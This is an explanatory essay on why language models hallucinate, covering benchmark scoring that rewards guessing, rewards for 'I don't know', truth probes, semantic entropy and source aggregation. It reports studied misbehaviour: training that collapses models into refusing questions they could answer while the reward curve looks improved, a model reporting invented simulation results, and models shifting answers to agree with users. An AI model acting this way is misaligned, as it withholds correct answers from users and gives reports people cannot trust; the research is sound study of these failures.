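The first half of the argument is a proof that writing valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test with no further training. Someone looks up the probability it gives each statement and labels the statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is:

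error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, the misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the cutoff and how often real text contains them.

The 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test. If the model gives an error a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|, it generates that error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test, where its share is 1/(2|E|). Now suppose the valid statements that the model puts below the cutoff make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model must also generate below-cutoff statements 30% of the time. Valid statements can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that 30%, because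 each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must be errors.

For a stranger's birthday, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 puts them all below the cutoff of 1/364, so it labels every true birthday an error and gets half the test wrong. By the theorem, it will then generate a wrong date at least 99.725% of the time. The actual figure is 364/365, or 99.726%.

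A second result estimates how many such facts there are. It extends a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, to cover questions and abstentions. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model may remember the facts it saw once. They matter because they indicate how many facts it never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. In the same way, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the training text never gave. With *s* as the share of facts seen once and *N* as the number of training examples, the bound for birthdays is:

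error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The bound holds with at least 99% probability. For a billion examples and *s* = 20%, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the lower bound is about 19% if δ is zero.

Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a form of calibration. This calibration concerns how often the model generates each kind of text, not the confidence it states. A model that declined to give any birthday it didn't know would be a better model, even though its δ would be large.

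Missing facts don't explain every error. Models have often invented references, even though most publications are mentioned in many places and few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The 2025 version of the paper gives an example in which no fact is missing. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

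The proof also leaves out the problem that Bengio and colleagues start from, that people write false things. According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2023 framework counts as a fact whatever the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia omits. Falsehoods learned from the training text would be in addition to the proof's minimum hallucination rate.

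### Why tests reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. But under right-or-wrong grading, declining never has the best expected score. A guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance, and developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods.

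Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairing software) and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Its guidelines give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an invented answer could score higher than an honest refusal. Several of the ten use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Some newer benchmarks subtract points for errors.

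For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison on all 4,326 questions. They then ran it again with a note telling the model to guess if unsure, because only right answers would earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
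| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini would rank first on an accuracy leaderboard based on the ordinary test, although GPT-5-mini did better when both models guessed. Declining to answer also made sense for GPT-5-mini, because when told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right.

### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before answering. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

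*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering beats declining exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, one with a 75% chance earns 0, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Guessing the stranger's birthday loses 2.99 on average. Under this rule, GPT-5-mini's ordinary SimpleQA answers would average −0.46 points and o4-mini's −2.10, so either model would have scored higher by declining every question.

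The rule requires less of a model than the Brier score does, because the model only has to determine whether its confidence is above or below *t*.

Researchers have penalized wrong answers for decades. What's new is that the proposal would state the penalty in the question, as some human exams do, and would do this in the main benchmarks instead of adding separate hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, a bold model scores higher when the penalty is small and a cautious one when it is large. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best in both cases by adjusting how often it answers.

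Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive with a simple method for reducing hallucination. A model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. They first ran this check without stating any penalty. Scores in the last two columns below include a one-point deduction for each error.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score | Score with check |
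|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. When the questions stated the penalty for an error, the check improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, although at 0 the researchers used a different version that picked the better of the two answers and never declined. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even with the penalty stated.

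This is good evidence that the usual scores discourage a useful fix. It is harder to know whether developers would build more cautious models if the scores changed. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample to the idea that they need to wait for that change, since it declined most SimpleQA questions and OpenAI released it while the leading benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

### Training a model to decline

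Developers can also reward "I don't know" during training. The basic method is to find questions the model gets wrong and train it to decline them.

An early method, *R-Tuning* (2023), fine-tuned LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters. One version taught the model to refuse with replies such as "I do not know the answer". The main version kept the correct answers in the training data and added expressions of uncertainty. On unanswerable questions, the first version declined far more often than models with ordinary fine-tuning.

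In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of R-Tuning for comparison. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the training target to "I don't know" if none was right. This is a generous definition of knowledge, because a model with a 2% chance of answering a question correctly would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, and so would learn to answer it.

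Their own method uses reinforcement learning with three rewards: +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the only rewards were +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, the model would learn nothing from a group of wrong answers and refusals, because every reply would have the same score. With three rewards, the refusals in that group score above the average and are reinforced. If a group has more right answers than wrong ones, refusals score below the average and become less likely.

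They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and tested it on that set's test questions and three other sets, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives averages over the four sets, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
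| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 55% |
| Two rewards | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Three rewards | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

With the third reward, the model gave 28.9 fewer wrong answers and 7.8 fewer right ones per hundred questions than with two rewards. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

*TIAR* (2026) shows that a reward of 0 for declining sets the threshold for answering at 50%, because an answer with a probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average. Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which by the same calculation set the threshold at 25% and 75%. Their results on CRAG, the question set used for training, let us compare the three rewards under different penalties. The accuracy figures and the last column are calculated.

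| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for "I don't know" gives the best balance, but their measure subtracts one point for an error. If it subtracts three points instead, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 does best, as expected from the scoring rule.

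Two later methods vary the reward for declining with the difficulty of the question. In *TIAR*, the reward for declining falls from 1 when every attempt at the question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and about 1 − *p* for declining, where *p* is the model's estimated chance of success. It then adjusts the reward for declining if the model declines too much or too little. In both methods, answering and declining still have the same expected reward when the chance of success is 50%, but the difference between them is made larger on very easy and very hard questions.

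### When training teaches a model to refuse everything

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward for short questions, giving 1 for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions on PopQA, a trivia test, and 27.5% on GPQA. Under that reward alone, a model could earn the full reward by declining every question, so the method relies on the model staying close to its original behavior, which includes answering questions it knows.

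*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how that restraint can fail when wrong answers cost points. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers. The push from the reward and the pull back toward the original model both contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. If answering everything loses points on average, training may teach the model to decline everything, including questions it could get right. Once the model rarely answers, both forces are too weak to bring it back quickly. The average reward rises toward zero throughout, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

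Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in their experiments stopped answering questions it could still solve. *KARL* (2026) also reports a collapse into refusal with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Once every reply in a group is a refusal, all the replies get the same score, so the model has nothing to learn from.

Comparing replies within a group can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. The algorithm divides rewards by their spread, so if seven of eight replies decline to answer and one is wrong, the wrong one receives the same negative signal whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Che and colleagues show that the confidence threshold for answering then moves to 50%. If the designers had set the penalty at 4.5 points, for a threshold of about 82%, they would be training the model to answer some questions on which it loses points on average.

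Collapse isn't certain. The proof assumes, among other things, that different questions share a simplified mechanism for deciding whether to answer, and it doesn't fully cover ordinary language models. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B answered 48.1% of CRAG questions wrongly and 30.6% correctly without documents. After training with three rewards, it still answered about a third of the questions and got about three quarters of those right.

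As a fix, Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and state its confidence, with both trained by a reward like the one Damani and colleagues used. Software then withholds answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold. This keeps refusal out of training, and a developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

### A familiar name can switch off refusal

Anthropic's 2025 research on activity inside its Claude models suggests why a model may answer when it should decline. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the researchers found that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, but circuits that respond to known people and things can override this default, sometimes wrongly.

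*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Michael Jordan, whose name activates features in Claude that switch off its refusal to answer. This is useful if someone asks which sport he played, because Claude has learned the answer. The name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may also be familiar enough to switch off the refusal. Claude can then invent an answer to a question about a detail of his work that it never learned. This error is possible because the refusal depends on whether the name is familiar, when it should depend on whether Claude has learned the particular fact.

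This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models declined more often when an artwork or research paper was invented than when it was real but obscure. It also fits Kalai and colleagues' example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can safely decline any question in the language, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. Learning a little about many subjects could therefore give a model more chances to hallucinate. The circuit explains only some hallucinations, though. A model could also give a wrong answer because it learned a fact incorrectly.

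### What declining costs

Refusal training can make a model decline questions it used to answer correctly, especially in subjects that training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The original model got 83.0% right. The R-Tuning version declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, while the version trained with three rewards declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

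Training on refusals may not be the only cause of R-Tuning's apparent extreme overcaution. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions, with no refusals, reduced math accuracy to 16.3%. Training on short answers probably damaged the model's ability to work through a problem, so the R-Tuning model may have no longer been able to solve many of the questions it declined.

Users may also prefer a model that answers. Someone who can easily check answers might reasonably choose o4-mini over GPT-5-mini because it gave more right answers on SimpleQA, despite its errors, but someone asking about a drug dose they can't check should not. Kalai and colleagues similarly compare inventing a meaning for an acronym with giving the wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so even a model that followed stated penalties perfectly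 would have to guess the right threshold in most conversations.

Declining to answer can also discard useful information when a question calls for a long answer. If one date in a biography is doubtful, leaving out the date is more useful than replacing the whole biography with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories don't cover hedges, requests for clarification or omissions like this one.

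### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers argue that language models will always hallucinate. The 2023 theorem seems to support them. No model can answer every question, because some facts were never recorded and some problems are too hard to compute. For example, no efficient program can reliably decrypt a message from a secure encryption system without the key.

Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem makes errors inevitable only for pretrained models with a small δ. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else, including the encrypted message, so it would never hallucinate. In a talk on the paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

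The reply is logically sound, but the database program avoids errors by answering only a fixed set of questions, and people use language models because they can answer new ones. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text. A general-purpose model could therefore eliminate hallucinations by declining to answer, but how many good answers it would lose depends on how well it can recognize its own mistakes. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, Wei and colleagues' Llama model still gave a wrong answer 15.5% of the time and declined the other 84.5%.

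## Whether language models already hold a usable estimate of truth

A model can decline the right questions, or state its confidence accurately, only if something in it distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Supporters of behavioral fixes generally think that an ordinary language model already contains a good estimate of what is true, and that training or software only has to make the model use it. If the model has no such estimate, developers need a new training target like the one Bengio and colleagues propose.

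Researchers have looked for this estimate by asking models about their own answers, comparing repeated answers to the same question, and examining the numbers a model computes internally.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they called P(True). Because each verdict is a single letter, its probability isn't split among different wordings of the same verdict.

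Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the largest model's answers overall. But without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Calibration improved when the prompt included 20 examples from the same test. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The table shows how well the largest model predicted this after training on trivia alone and after training on four subjects, including the three in the table.

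| Test | Trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Four subjects: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

After training on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but the probabilities it gave were poor. On story completion, its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Training on examples from those subjects fixed most of this, so the model could learn to predict its success there but hadn't learned to do so from trivia alone.

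### Comparing several answers

A method called semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, without asking the model to judge anything. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) applied it by having models answer each question several times. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model may sometimes give the right protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

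Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the simplest version of semantic entropy, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, is:

H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

The table applies this formula to invented sets of ten answers.

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
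| What is the capital of France? | 10 Paris | 0 |
| What does sotorasib target? | 6 KRAS G12C, 3 KRAS G12D, 1 another protein | 0.90 |
| When was a stranger born? | 10 different dates | 2.30 |
| Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon with the naked eye? | 10 yes | 0 |

The second figure is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30. Grouping matters because "Paris" might appear in four wordings, used four, three, two and one times. Software that counted each wording as a different answer would give the France question an entropy of 1.28, higher than the sotorasib question's.

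Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. Semantic entropy also needs no examples of right and wrong answers, but it depends on grouping answers sensibly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the software counted these as different and raised a false alarm.

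The Great Wall question shows a bigger weakness, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time, and the entropy will then be as low as for Paris. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set.

The share of answers in a group can differ from the probability that the group is right. In an example from Dixon, a model assessing a patient gives a total of 60% to phrases that mean the case is urgent, but comparison with known cases might show that a 60% total corresponds to a 51% chance of urgency.

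### Signals behind the answer

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing text) and predicts whether a statement is true. They train the probe on statements labeled true or false, without changing the language model.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. Yet a probe trained on the model's activations for arguments with other logical structures separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

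Most of that information had reached the model's output. The model always scored "yes" above "no" as its next token, but the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, and the size of the gap alone gave an AUROC of 0.89. Counting an answer as "yes" only if the gap exceeded a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the gap's.

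This is good evidence that a simple fix can sometimes recover a judgment that the model's answers don't reflect. But the premises were in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall any facts. In another task, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked about its final position. When the path was long, neither the probe (0.58) nor the lead (0.54) did much better than chance. Apparently the model hadn't worked out where the ant was, so there was no correct judgment to recover.

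Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested output probabilities on facts about the world. They compared how likely a model was to produce a claim after a phrase introducing a factual statement and after one introducing a non-factual statement. They then multiplied the prior odds that the claim is true by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is Bayes' rule apart from an adjustment for length.

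Both probabilities are for the same sentence, so the effects of unusual wording should partly cancel. The estimate still depends heavily on the prior. If a claim is three times as likely under the factual condition as under the other, the probability that it is true is 75% when half of all claims are true, but 25% when only one in ten is.

They tried this on 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using short statements in eight languages. The average AUROC was 0.778 in English but 0.581 in Hindi, although the Hindi statements were translations of the same facts. Hindi's calibration error was low (0.060), mainly because the estimates stayed near 50%. Across all languages the Brier score was 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would get. Post-training also seemed to weaken the signal. AUROC was 0.736 for models before post-training and 0.652 for post-trained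 models prompted in their usual chat format.

### Where probes fail

A probe that has found a general representation of truth should work on statements unlike those in its training set. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was close to 0, which means the probe scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every comparison. It may have been detecting whether the city and country belonged together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not".

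Probes in the middle layers handled negation well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also disputes the idea that probes can't handle negation, and argues that success depends more on the language model than on the probe.

Probes generalized less well on counting claims. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained useful information that the first probe missed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks, although those trained on one set of factual questions often worked on another.

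*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that such failures don't rule out a general representation of truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They were close to chance (about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. But a probe trained on all these cases worked on all of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also reports a case where one probe failed even though another could recover the truth from the activations.

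Finding the general signal therefore requires labeled examples of many kinds of statements, including the kinds of falsehoods we want to catch. The model also may not use this signal when it answers. When Ying and colleagues shifted the model's activations along the general truth direction, its answers got slightly worse.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* poses a harder problem for the view that models hold a hidden estimate of truth. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, negated them, rearranged their words or translated them, then trained new probes on the altered text. On simple, unaltered true-or-false statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The probes performed worse as the text became less like ordinary training text, even for questions the model could answer correctly. Because the researchers had retrained the probes, they attribute the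 decline to the model's own representations. Larger Llama models were no more robust.

Some errors may look almost the same as correct answers inside the model. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may state that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. The same association could help it correctly name the city where he began his political career. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025) identified errors like this by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. They attributed an error to a strong association with the name if blocking changed the model's output more than it did for an average correct answer.

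In Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on strong associations, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is true. This is consistent with the way familiar names switch off Claude's refusals. Refusal training also worked less well on errors based on strong associations. The model learned to decline only 33% of the questions that produced them, compared with 82% for other errors.

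Strong associations caused 16% of the errors overall, and about 29% of the errors on the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. People probably ask more about well-known subjects, so these errors, which are the hardest to detect, may be more common in everyday use than in a test full of obscure names.

### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

A usable estimate of truth should also obey the rules of probability. A model breaks them if it gives one finalist a 60% chance of winning a match and the other 50%. If it paid $0.60 for a bet on the first and $0.50 for a bet on the second, with the winning bet returning $1, it would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whoever won. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) looked for contradictions of this kind in models' forecasts of real events.

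When the models were asked about related events in separate conversations, their answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could therefore apply the rules when they could see their earlier answers. But a number given in a new conversation may partly depend on that conversation, rather than being a stable probability that the model already held.

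Filbry and colleagues then tested how models update on evidence. They invented classes of protein and experiments to tell them apart, and gave the models the starting probabilities and the information needed to work out how likely each result was. Without reasoning, the models soon departed from Bayes' rule. By the end, they gave the correct class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a program using Bayes' rule did.

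With reasoning turned on, recent models came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B identified the correct class as accurately as the program did. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation, but it could not run one and reported invented results. With access to Python, it ran a simulation and matched the program.

That is a large advance on the models in earlier research. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that those models violated a basic condition of Bayesian learning even in simple synthetic tests. But the protein problem supplied everything needed to calculate the answer. A model can calculate perfectly from numbers in a prompt and still hold a false belief about Obama's birthplace, even if its probabilities about that birthplace are consistent with one another.

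A model's fluency in talking about belief is even weaker evidence. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, found that models usually recognized that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Their written reasoning suggested that the models were recalling a rule about such sentences rather than working out what the speaker believed.

### Which errors each approach could reach

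Supporters of behavioral fixes can fairly claim that models contain information about their errors that their answers leave out. If a model guesses a birthday, sampling its answer repeatedly will usually reveal the guess. Sometimes a model ranks claims fairly well and its main problem is calibration, as with Claude Opus 5 on the biology hypotheses. Recalibration can then fix much of the problem without a new kind of model.

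The case for a new training target is stronger when an error comes from a confident false association, because the model may repeat the error every time and its activations may resemble those for a correct answer. Training a model to find explanations that fit all the records about Obama, as Bengio and colleagues propose, might help, but nobody has shown that it would.

Neither side has much evidence yet about the best models, because most of these experiments used models with 70 billion parameters or fewer and the results on scale are mixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved as models grew, while Haller and colleagues found no such gain in robustness to rewording.

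## Whether truth can be learned where there is no answer key

Most training for behavioral fixes uses questions with known answers, so that a person or program can mark the model's replies right or wrong. Bengio and colleagues think their Predictor could often work without an answer key, by inferring truth as the best explanation of what people say and measure. Statisticians have used a simple version of this idea since the 1970s.

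### Inferring answers and reliability together

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates each observer's error rates in patient records, even though nobody can check the records against the patient's true response. It uses a loop called expectation-maximization (EM), which can start by guessing that the majority is right about everything. The loop scores each observer against that guess, uses the scores to calculate a new probability for each answer, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

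Suppose five sources answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". Sources A and B are right 90% of the time and C, D and E are right 60% of the time, but the software isn't given these rates. The sources make their mistakes independently. On one question, A and B answer "yes" and the other three answer "no".

A majority vote would give "no". But across the whole list, A and B match the majority about 86% of the time, and C, D and E match it about 68% of the time. Those scores already give "yes" a probability of about 78%. With enough questions, later rounds should bring the scores close to the true accuracies. Each source then multiplies the odds by its accuracy divided by its error rate, or the reverse if it answers "no":

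(0.9 / 0.1)² × (0.4 / 0.6)³ = 24

The odds are 24 to 1 in favor of "yes", a probability of 96%, so the two reliable sources outweigh the three poor ones.

The software can work out the accuracies from how often the sources agree. A and B agree on 82% of the questions, A and C on 58%, and C and D on 52%. One other set of accuracies would produce the same agreement rates, with A and B right 10% of the time and the others 40%, because sources that are usually wrong also agree. The method therefore has to assume that the sources are right more often than not. If most people are wrong about a whole subject, it will learn their errors as the truth.

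### When sources repeat one another

Now suppose D and E copy all their answers from C. The three always agree, so they always form the majority. The loop gives them a perfect score in the first round, and later rounds never correct it. A and B score 58%, which is how often they agree with C.

| | Accuracy given to A and B | Accuracy given to C, D and E | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources, first round | 86% | 68% | 78% |
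| Independent sources, final round | 90% | 60% | 96% |
| D and E copy C, every round | 58% | 100% | 0% |

Software that accounted for the copying would count C, D and E as one source. The odds in favor of "yes" would then be 54 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Instead, the software treats "no" as certain based on a source that is wrong 40% of the time.

Knowing each source's accuracy doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three language models, two of which share much of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes. A method that uses the correct error rates for all three but treats their errors as independent gives the opposite answer to the correct calculation.

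Shared mistakes can also reveal copying. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) note in *Data Fusion* that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often give the same right answer but seldom the same wrong one. Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time on questions with five possible wrong answers. By Dong and colleagues' formulas, they would give the same wrong answer to about 3% of the questions if they were independent, and to about 33% if one copied 80% of its answers from the other. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about ten, while each shared right answer multiplies them by only about 1.5. On yes-or-no questions, a shared mistake would multiply the odds by only 2.2, because there is only one wrong answer to give.

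Nobody knows at first which shared answers are mistakes, so the software estimates the answers, the sources' accuracy and the copying in turn. Dong and colleagues stress that it has to account for copying starting in the first round. Otherwise a source with many copies can dominate the vote, and its errors will look like truths that several sources share, as C's did.

They tested the method on lists of authors from 877 online bookstores, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. The most common list was right for 71% of the books. Weighting the stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, and allowing for both accuracy and copying raised it to 87%. A vote among the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for only 58%.

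This is good evidence that software can recover the truth when the most common answer is wrong, at least if enough sources have checked for themselves. Any bookseller with a copy of the book could check the authors' names on the cover, but on many other subjects, most people rely on the same few experts or textbooks.

Sources can also share mistakes without copying. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models which of two answers was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five models with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

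10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes when used as judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

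Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which judges make the same mistakes. This is practical, but the trusted examples are themselves a small answer key.

Bengio and colleagues' Predictor would have a richer model and more kinds of data than any of these methods. Its theories could cover who copied whom and why people make claims, and its data would include measurements as well as opinions. But a richer model can also explain the same records in more ways.

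### Truth or informed opinion

In the copying example, the software had a variable for the right answer, but that variable ended up representing whatever C said. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data fit more than one meaning of the variable. Similarly, the Predictor's variable labeled "X is true" could come to mean "informed people would say X".

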